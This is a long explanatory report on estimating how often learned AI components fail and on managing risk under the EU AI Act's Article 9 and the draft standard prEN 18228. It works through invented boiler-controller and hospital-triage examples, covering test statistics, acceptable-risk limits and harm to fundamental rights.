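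This supports the step-by-step calculation more than it supports the grid. An assessor could report a poisoning probability of 1/8,000, with a range, and leave out the word "serious" without losing any information. The labels are useful mainly because authorities in different countries need a common threshold for sending an alert, and any threshold will separate some cases that are nearly identical. The labels are much less useful than the probabilities and harms themselves for deciding which of two dangerous products to address first.

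The calculation also helps assessors find the source of a disagreement. If one inspector rates the boiler's risk as serious and another as medium, their worksheets might show that they agree about the flue and the alarm and differ only on the controller's error rate, which one puts at 1/100 and the other at 1/2,000. They can then ask the maker for its evidence on that figure.

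## Estimating how often a learned component will fail

The boiler's risk level depended mostly on how often its learned controller sets a dangerous mixture, and so far that figure has been an assumption. Developers have the controller's error rate on a test set (examples they kept out of the training data). Converting that rate into the probability of a dangerous mixture over the boiler's lifetime takes several steps, most of which need information the test set doesn't contain.

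### From test errors to lifetime risk

Suppose the controller chooses the wrong air setting for 1 in 1,000 of the sensor readings in its test set, so it is 99.9% accurate. This and the other boiler figures below are invented.

A risk assessment needs the error rate per use, which here means per start of the boiler. This rate can't be worked out from the controller's accuracy alone. For example, a controller might take 200 readings during a start and respond correctly to 99.9% of readings overall. One wrong setting lasts a fraction of a second and does no harm, but 30 in a row let carbon monoxide build up. If the errors are random, 30 in a row will practically never happen. If the gas in the pipe causes them, the controller may get every reading wrong during a start, and carbon monoxide would build up in one start in 1,000.

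Automated driving has the same problem, because a car's software analyses many camera images every second. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) group the software's mistakes into patterns, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images from a drive. They then work out which patterns would cause a crash in a given situation, such as when the car is waiting to turn left. Developers can test for those patterns and ignore harmless errors, such as missing a distant vehicle.

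Some of the boiler's errors are also harmless, because too much air only wastes energy. If one lasting error in ten lets in too little air, the controller sets a dangerous mixture in 1 of every 10,000 starts in the worse of the two cases above.

If each start has a probability p of going wrong, the probability that all N starts go well is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one dangerous mixture is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a boiler that starts 5,000 times in its life, this is

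1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

One example in the previous section assumed a lifetime error rate of 1/2,000. To achieve that over 5,000 starts, the controller could set a dangerous mixture only about once in 2,000 × 5,000 = 10 million starts.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose the maker tests n starts and sees no dangerous mixture. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The maker can look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

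(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence here means that a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n.

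To show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million, the maker needs 30 million starts without a failure. At a minute each, that would take one test rig 57 years, or 100 rigs about seven months. If one start produces a dangerous mixture, the maker needs about 47 million starts in total, with no other failures.

The next table uses the risk grid and the earlier assumption that one dangerous mixture in 80 poisons someone.

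| Risk level the maker wants to show | Lifetime error rate must be below | Error rate per start must be below | Clean starts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or lower | 1/125 | 1 in 620,000 | 1.9 million |
| Medium or lower | 1/1,250 | 1 in 6.2 million | 19 million |
| Low | 1/12,500 | 1 in 62 million | 190 million |

Small tests can rule out common failures. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a tool that uses language models to turn written descriptions into engineering models. All 604 cases eventually succeeded, so the failure rate for similar cases is probably below 0.5%.

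Rare failures are much harder to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a safety test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set. If a model produces harmful output for 1 prompt in 1,000, a clean result is 77% as likely as it would be at half that rate. A clean result is therefore little evidence that the model has the lower rate rather than the higher one.

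Engineers knew about this problem long before machine learning became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considered software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, concluded that the reliability society requires of its most critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who took this to mean one fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can do.

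### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three makes assumptions that are each doubtful for learned systems: that the trials are independent, that test conditions match those of use, and that the system stays the same.

**Independence.** Suppose the maker runs 30 million starts using 300 blends of gas, and the controller behaves the same way every time it receives a given blend. Those starts amount to only 300 trials, which show that the controller fails on less than 3/300 = 1% of blends. Repeated attempts at one task raise the same problem for language models, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting them as independent trials.

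The way testers count their tests can change the estimate considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false detections among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component once for every condition it was tested under gives 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its safety verdict on the 20 components. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming tests are independent can make estimates extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

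**Matching conditions.** Reliability engineers describe how people will use a system with an operational profile, which lists the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Tests must follow the same proportions. Say the controller fails once in 20 million starts on familiar gas and once in 100,000 on unfamiliar gas. If unfamiliar gas makes up 0.5% of the test starts, the overall rate is

0.995 × 1/20,000,000 + 0.005 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million,

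and the controller meets the target. If suppliers then change their sources and unfamiliar gas rises to 5%, the rate becomes about 1 in 1.8 million. The lifetime error rate goes from 1/2,000 to about 1/365, and the risk from medium to high, although the controller is exactly the same. A change like this between test and use is called distribution shift.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes the operational profile in the estimate. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often small changes to an input cause errors in each region, and weights the results by how often the system will receive inputs from that region. A maker can therefore recalculate the error rate when use changes, but the method cannot show how often a gas that nobody expected will occur.

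Thirty million starts without a failure are evidence only about the version of the controller that was tested. Retraining can change the controller's behaviour on any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly, so in principle the count starts again at zero. A company that updates its model every month would need to complete the whole test campaign within each month. The problem is worse for products built on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model without involving the product maker.

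### Language models that answer differently each time

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a tester who runs a prompt once sees only one of many possible answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the likeliest word, answers can differ because the load on the server affects how the computer rounds numbers, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

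Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran each safety prompt 100 times on a small Google model. The model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater then compared four models on about 225 prompts. Three runs produced no failure in 81.7% of model-prompt combinations, but longer tests often revealed occasional failures. This is unsurprising, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95³ ≈ 86% chance of passing three runs. Models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two on the longer one.

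Broadwater concludes that short tests underestimate how often models fail. However, repeating the same prompts should not raise the average failure rate. It instead reveals that many prompts that seem safe in a short test sometimes fail.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

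AI agents are inconsistent too. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen completed 50.7% of the tasks all three times and Gemini only 42.5%. For a risk assessment, the share of tasks that an agent completes every time is more useful than the average success rate, because a user needs the procedure to work whenever an emergency occurs.

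An average can also stay the same while individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of the scores varied, depending on the model.

Newer models are more accurate but only slightly more reliable, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two test sets. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on general assistant tasks. Two test sets are a narrow basis for generalizing about the whole industry, but the result is a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy.

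Inconsistent behaviour may at least be a warning sign of failure. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly in conditions where they used much the same tools each time, and 61.2% where their choice of tools varied more. Testers can measure this variation without knowing the right answers, but they would miss an agent that makes the same mistake every time, as the boiler controller might with an unfamiliar gas.

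### Ways around the testing problem

The maker could limit the conditions in which the controller operates. For example, a sensor could measure the gas and switch the boiler to a fixed air setting whenever the blend is outside the tested range. Engineers working on automated driving call such a range an operational design domain, and *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) proposes using the idea for high-risk AI generally. The maker then doesn't need to know how the controller handles every possible gas. But the sensor can miss an unusual blend, and the estimate must include the probability that it does.

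Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, even their billion-to-one target would take only 1.3 years of testing. A boiler that starts about once a day could be tested almost this quickly if a computer simulated the combustion. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the doubt is then about whether the simulation and the program that checks its results are correct. If the checking program caught only one dangerous mixture in ten, a test with no detected failures would support a claim ten times weaker. The simulation will also omit any gas that its developers did not think of.

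An independent safeguard reduces the amount of testing much further. Suppose a carbon monoxide sensor shuts the burner down and misses only one dangerous mixture in 1,000. To keep the combined rate at 1 in 10 million starts, the controller may err once in 10,000, which the maker can show with 30,000 clean starts. Another 3,000 clean trials would establish the sensor's rate. This works only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If the gas that causes the controller's errors also makes the sensor miss one dangerous mixture in ten, the controller needs 3 million clean starts.

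With a language model, the safeguard might send low-confidence answers to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' average confidence matched their success rate better than older models' did. On the general assistant tasks, however, newer models' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so such a safeguard could still let many wrong answers through.

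Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. A conservative version asks for only a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Say that, after reviewing the design, the engineers are 80% confident that the controller errs at most once in 100 million starts. The calculation takes exactly that rate for the good case, and for the remaining 20% it assumes a rate just above the limit of 1 in 10 million. The odds in favour of the good case begin at 4 to 1, and n clean starts multiply them by about

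e^(n × (1/10,000,000 − 1/100,000,000)).

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, which requires 17 million clean starts. If the engineers were only 50% confident at first, they would need 33 million, more than under the rule of three. The reduction in testing therefore comes entirely from the engineers' earlier confidence, which needs its own evidence. Salako and Zhao extend the approach to tests that may not be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of starting beliefs and reports a range of results, but its method does not suit agents that remember earlier tasks.

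Two newer methods use fewer samples to estimate how often rare language model failures occur. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for how likely the original model was to give each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error can still move a product by one row of the risk grid. The forecasts also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so distribution shift remains a problem.

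If none of this yields a credible number, assessors can rate the probability in words or assume that the failure will happen. For the boiler, assuming failure makes the probability of poisoning 1/80, which is a serious risk. The maker then has to reduce the risk with safeguards whose reliability it can show. For AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing and keeping the measures separate, so that a good average cannot make up for frequent rule-breaking.

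### Whether the numbers help or mislead

Some safety engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether. They argue that software fails because of design faults, and that nobody can put a probability on those. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with these critics, whom they describe as seeing demands for such figures as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Ladkin (2005) objects more narrowly to claims of extremely low rates of dangerous failure that nobody can demonstrate, and recommends "simply to give them up".

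Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. They consider it a benefit of the method if a calculation shows little reason to trust a system before release. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that a company that follows a standard without estimating reliability may miss chances to reduce risk, but doubts that an estimate is practical in every case.

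Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, thinks the value of testing a model on sample prompts depends on how rare the harm is. A few hundred prompts can give good evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. But if the suspected rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds of that rate relative to a rate half as high. For such rare harms, Kaur thinks assessors should rely mainly on other kinds of evidence. This could include tests designed to provoke the failure, as long as an unsafe model is much more likely to fail them than a safe one.

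Much of the disagreement disappears if companies report which failure rates their tests can rule out. A boiler maker with a million clean starts can say that the error rate is probably below 3 in a million per start. Over the boiler's life, the probability of poisoning could then be as high as about 1/5,400, which is a serious risk. The boiler may be far safer, but the tests do not show that. If the maker instead writes "1/2,000" for the controller's lifetime error rate because its engineers think that sounds right, the figure looks just as precise and lowers the risk level to medium. A reported failure rate of 0% is no better without the number of trials, since it could mean no failures in 20 trials or none in 30 million.

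## Deciding what risk is acceptable and reducing the rest

After measuring how often its product fails, a company must still decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to make this decision through a documented process. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them for the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or what counts as acceptable. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a company selling software to hospitals doesn't have to solve their staff shortages, but it should expect tired nurses to use its product in crowded rooms.

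The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. According to the scope reproduced by iTeh Standards, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

### The steps, with what goes in and what comes out

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended purpose and the stages of the system's life | A schedule of tasks and the people responsible for them |
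| Acceptability criteria | Company policy, the law, the state of the art, the views of people affected | Written limits for each risk and for all of them together |
| Analysis | The intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, the system's characteristics | Harm scenarios, each with a severity and a probability |
| Evaluation | The scenarios and the limits | A list of risks that need reducing |
| Testing | A test plan, with metrics and thresholds set in advance | A test report |
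| Control | The risks that need reducing | Measures, with evidence that they are in place and work |
| Residual risk | New estimates that take account of the measures | Acceptance of each risk, or a return to control |
| Overall residual risk | All the remaining risks together | A decision about the system as a whole |
| Review | The plan and all the results | Confirmation, before release, that the company has done what it planned |

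The provider keeps the resulting records in a risk management file. Article 9 requires testing whenever appropriate during development, and in any case before release, so testing is not limited to its place in the table. The whole process continues for as long as the system is in use, and data from monitoring after the sale can lead the provider to revisit any step.

### Setting limits for a triage tool

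One example is a triage tool for hospital emergency departments. The tool, its maker and all the figures are invented. A nurse enters a patient's complaint, age, temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and a machine-learning model suggests one of five levels of urgency. Patients at the two most urgent levels see a doctor at once, while the others wait.

The hazard is delayed treatment of a serious illness. In one harm scenario, an 80-year-old arrives with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but has no fever. The tool suggests the fourth level, the nurse accepts it, and the patient collapses in the waiting room three hours later.

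The company's plan puts an emergency doctor in charge of the harm scenarios and a statistician in charge of the tests. Its directors decide how to set the limits, which the draft standard lists among management's responsibilities. The company estimates from hospital records that when nurses work without the tool, delays due to triage kill or permanently injure 10 patients in every million. The directors want the tool to be safer than the practice it replaces, so they allow at most 8 such cases per million patients in total, and at most 5 from any one cause.

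The company should write these limits down before it analyses the risks. Otherwise it could find out what the tool achieves and then declare that level acceptable.

In the analysis, the team estimates that 20,000 of every million patients need treatment at once. The first version of the model rates 5% of them too low. Nurses notice the mistake in 80% of these cases, and a tenth of the patients whose cases they miss die or suffer permanent injury:

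1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 per million.

This is four times the limit of 5, so the evaluation puts underrated emergencies on the list of risks to reduce.

### Changing the design before adding warnings

Article 9 sets much the same order for reducing risks as the gas appliance rules. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. It must then add protective measures, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers, here the hospitals, the information they need and, where appropriate, training. This order puts the measures that depend least on people first. A safer design protects a patient without relying on an exhausted nurse to have read a warning and remember it at the right moment.

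**Design.** The developers find that the training data include few older patients who had sepsis without a fever. They add more records of such patients and retrain the model, which lowers the share of emergencies it underrates from 5% to 3%. The expected harm falls to 12 per million, still more than twice the limit.

**Protection.** The company adds a timer that prompts staff to measure waiting patients' vital signs again every 30 minutes and calls a doctor if they have worsened. A trial suggests that this reduces the share of missed patients who come to serious harm from one in 10 to one in 25. The result is

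1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.2 × 1/25 = 4.8 per million,

which is just within the limit.

The company warns in the instructions that the model performs worst on sepsis without fever, and it trains each hospital's nurses. It doesn't count the benefit of training in its risk calculation, because a temporary nurse on a night shift may not have attended.

The company then tests its assumptions with the tool in use. In a simulation, nurses who see the model's suggestion before forming their own judgment notice only 60% of its mistakes, compared with the 80% the company had assumed. The expected harm doubles to 9.6 per million, and the tool fails again.

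Under Article 9, the company should look for a design change before turning to the cheapest response, a message telling nurses to check every suggestion. The company changes the software to hide the model's rating until the nurse has entered one, and then use the more urgent of the two. In a new simulation, nurses again correct 80% of the mistakes, which brings the figure back to 4.8.

The company may have to reduce a risk further even after meeting its own limit. Article 9 requires reduction through design "as far as technically feasible" and makes no exception for risks that already meet the provider's criteria. If another simple change would halve the remaining harm, the company would need a good reason to reject it. Article 9 also mentions an "appropriate balance" between measures, so the company has some room to argue that a change would cause more harm elsewhere than it prevents.

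### Testing against thresholds set in advance

The company needs evidence for the 3% in the calculation. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company therefore cannot test the model on patients whose records it used for training.

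Suppose the test plan requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of emergencies the model underrates to be at most 3%. The retrained model underrates 96 of 4,000 emergencies, or 2.4%, and the interval extends to about 2.9%, so it passes. If the company had tested only 400 emergencies and found 10 mistakes, the measured rate would have been almost the same, at 2.5%. But the interval would have extended above 4%, and the model would have failed because the sample was too small to rule out a rate above 3%.

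A team that had not set a threshold in advance could see 3.4% and decide that anything below 4% was good enough. It could also switch to a more flattering metric, such as accuracy across all patients, most of whom are not emergency cases.

The draft standard also has a clause on testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests in the place where people will use the system. The company could run the model in two hospitals without showing nurses its ratings, then compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients. This would not test how nurses respond to the model, so the company still needs its simulation.

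### Judging what remains

Each risk can be acceptable even though the total is not. Using the more urgent of two ratings sends more patients straight to a doctor, so others wait longer. The company estimates that this seriously harms 2.5 patients per million. When the software fails, the resulting confusion harms another 1.5. Each figure is below 5, but the total is

4.8 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8.8 per million,

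which exceeds the overall limit of 8. The company adds a backup server and a paper form that staff can use immediately, cutting the harm from outages to 0.3 and the total to 7.6.

The EU's guidelines for market surveillance authorities advise against adding up the risks of different scenarios, because an assessor can always invent more scenarios. Addition makes more sense here, since the company counted each cause once and measured the same kind of harm each time. The total still leaves out hazards nobody identified. Estimating each cause separately can also miss connections between them, such as an outage on the night when the department is fullest.

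In the final review, someone checks that the company has carried out its plan and that the file supports the conclusion. For example, if the simulation used only experienced nurses, the company needs new evidence for the 80% figure before release.

### From medical devices to AI

The draft standard takes its basic terms, such as "hazard" and "residual risk", from ISO/IEC Guide 51. It takes its definitions of "severity" and "risk management" from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which gives similar advice to writers of medical-device standards. The term "risk management file" comes from the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

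The draft also takes its structure from ISO 14971. Both start with management responsibilities and staff competence, then cover risk analysis, evaluation and control, overall residual risk, review, and collecting information after release. The AI draft adds separate clauses on acceptability criteria, the system's life cycle and testing. A separate testing clause makes sense because developers often cannot predict a learned model's behaviour from its design.

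Article 9 puts control measures in almost the same order as ISO 14971, which starts with inherently safe design, then adds protective measures, and ends with information and training. Guide 51 has a similar sequence for products in general. ISO 14971 has also long required manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without telling them what level to choose, which is the most disputed feature of the AI draft.

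### Why standards on organisational risk did not fit

Companies already had international standards on risk management and AI. ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 applies that approach to AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) describes it as guidance that organisations developing, producing, deploying or using AI can adapt to their own context. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for the management system through which an organisation governs its AI.

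These standards mostly consider risk from the organisation's point of view. For the triage company, such risks include a late launch, a lawsuit and a lost customer. Buying insurance could reduce its risk from a lawsuit, but would not reduce the number of patients who die in waiting rooms. An organisation may also sensibly take a large risk for a large reward, but product-safety law does not let a company offset harm to patients against its profits.

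The European Commission formally assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's separate requirement for a quality management system. It explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that the standard has a different overall aim and uses a fundamentally different concept of risk from the Act's. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, had made a similar decision in 2024 when it declined to develop the risk management standard with the international bodies because of the particular European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

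ISO/IEC 42001 does include an assessment of an AI system's effects on individuals and society. A company that already follows it will have useful records and clear responsibilities, but would still need to show that the risk from a particular product is acceptable. The European draft excludes the management of risks faced by organisations from its scope and deals with ISO 31000 in an annex.

### Where the standards stand

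On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18228 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and the public can comment. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, describes a 12-week ballot, which would have ended on 30 July, but the German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on a German and English version until 11 November. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the enquiry result by early December. The standard's planned publication date is still 30 March 2027.

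The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, so providers who follow it are now presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it applies to all sectors and sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Following it does not establish that the risk from a triage tool is acceptable.

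EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal three months after its adoption. If prEN 18228 appears on schedule and its citation takes as long, it will be cited in early July 2027, five months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to listed uses. If it were delayed by six months, providers would have to start complying with Article 9 without a cited standard on risk management.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill such gaps. It did not plan to write "common specifications", the Commission's own substitute for a standard, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. JTC 21 is also preparing a checklist for AI risk management, according to Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*.

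Parts of Article 9 may stop applying to AI in regulated products. The amended Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where a product law offers equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. The triage company's tool is also a medical device, so the company cannot yet be sure which parts of Article 9 it will have to follow alongside medical-device law.

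### Should providers judge their own risks?

Suppose a rival company builds an identical triage tool but sets its limit at 30 serious injuries or deaths per million patients. It could release the first version, which harms 20 per million, without retraining the model or adding a timer. Both companies would have written down their criteria, analysed the risks and compared the results with their limits.

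The problem gets worse once the Official Journal cites the standard, because following it then creates a presumption of conformity. This "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If both companies had followed the standard, an authority that objected to the rival's tool would have to show why the limit of 30 was wrong. The rival, which saves money with a lenient limit, would have chosen that limit itself, and the patients exposed to the risk might have had no say.

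The main public challenge to the AI standards concerns who writes them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since a 2016 ruling, and argued that they should therefore meet the EU's principles of openness and accountability. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its working documents and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

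This complaint makes the missing limits harder to defend. If a private committee lets private companies set the acceptable level of risk, no elected body decides how many patients a triage tool may harm.

In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group writing the risk management standard. The Commission also argued that industry must be involved because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. But outsiders cannot check the survey, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with industrial clients.

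In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage more transparency. The decision largely clears the Commission's oversight but leaves open whether the standard should contain limits.

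The best reason for omitting a universal limit is that prEN 18228 covers products as different as exam scoring and boiler controls. A maximum number of deaths would be meaningless for software that ranks job applicants. But limits could still be set for one kind of product. Triage tools, for example, all do similar work and can cause similar harm, so experts could compare them on the same scale.

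Under the draft, providers must take into account the state of the art, meaning what the field generally accepts as good practice. If several established tools harm fewer than 8 patients per million, the provider of a rival tool will struggle to justify a limit of 30 per million. This comparison is less useful for a new kind of system, which may have no established practice to be compared with. The state of the art also does not necessarily include the latest experimental research, so a whole industry could lag behind what is possible and still meet the requirement.

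**Consultation.** The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a company cannot set that level on financial grounds alone. The triage company could ask patients' groups whether they would accept 8 serious injuries or deaths per million in exchange for shorter queues. The draft allows organisations to speak for affected people and describes consultation as useful for defining the criteria. However, it defines consultation as seeking views before a decision, and the provider still makes that decision.

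People in CEN and CENELEC's member countries can also comment on the draft itself during the enquiry, without belonging to a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. But their comments may not change the first edition. Under the exceptional measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip its final vote after a successful enquiry, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, critics who asked for limits could wait years for an answer.

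A notified body would examine the triage tool as a medical device and could question a limit of 30. Outside checks are a strong reply for medical products but a weak one for most of Annex III, because most other listed systems need no outside assessment.

The Commission must also check the standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. The Commission says its checklist includes whether a standard is clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". A standard that let two companies choose limits of 8 and 30 for the same tool might seem to fail this test, though its supporters could argue that a choice isn't arbitrary if the provider has to justify it with objective evidence, which the draft covers in an annex. Whether the standard passes will probably depend on how much evidence the final text requires. When the Commission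 reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

Written criteria are still a considerable improvement on ALTAI, which has no question about what risk an organisation would refuse to accept. The rival's limit of 30 would be on record, and it would be very hard to defend if someone, such as an inspector, compared it with the 10 cases per million that occur without any tool. For uses like triage, a more specific standard could build that comparison into the rules for every company by requiring that a tool cause no more serious harm than the practice it replaces. Each company could still set a stricter limit.

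## Including harm to fundamental rights

The triage company could set limits because people can recognise and count deaths and permanent injuries. A tool that ranks job applicants can discriminate against them or reveal their private information without injuring anyone. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights in the same process as risks to health and safety. Providers therefore need a way to judge how severe such harms are and how much, if any, is acceptable.

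### A precedent in product safety

Since 2015, the severity scale that market surveillance authorities use has covered harm other than injury, rating it by size and reversibility. The European Commission's examples of what such harm can affect are the environment, animals, energy resources, property, public security and economic transactions. Authorities must adapt the assessment to the aims of the law that protects the affected interest.

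The list of examples doesn't include fundamental rights, but it is open-ended and the AI Act protects those rights, so an authority could probably use the same scale for them. Reversibility is a sensible measure of harm to many of these rights. For example, an employer can reopen a wrongly rejected application a few days later, but not three years after someone else got the job.

The probability scale is harder to apply to these harms. A hammer usually endangers one person at a time, but one installation of a ranking tool may judge thousands. Suppose the tool wrongly denies 80 of 10,000 applicants an interview each year, and the severity is 2. The probability of harm to each applicant is 1/125, which the risk grid rates as high. The probability that the installation harms somebody during its lifetime is almost 1, which the grid rates as serious. The regulation refers to the product's lifetime,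 so the second calculation fits its wording better. But that calculation gives the same result for a tool that harms 8,000 people a year, so an assessor also has to report the number affected.

### What counts as harm in the draft AI standard

The draft standard prEN 18228 counts interference with a fundamental right as harm and defines interference as "impairment of the protection provided". According to the text available from iTeh Standards, interference requires no material or immaterial damage. Looking at another person's private data without consent is an interference even if it has no further consequences. The victim doesn't have to know about the interference, as with covert surveillance. Assessors can consider whether people feel that a system has violated their rights, but those feelings don't determine whether an interference has occurred.

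The draft also separates rights by how strongly the law protects them. The law never allows limits on an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, even in a declared emergency. It allows interference with a qualified right, such as privacy, under certain conditions.

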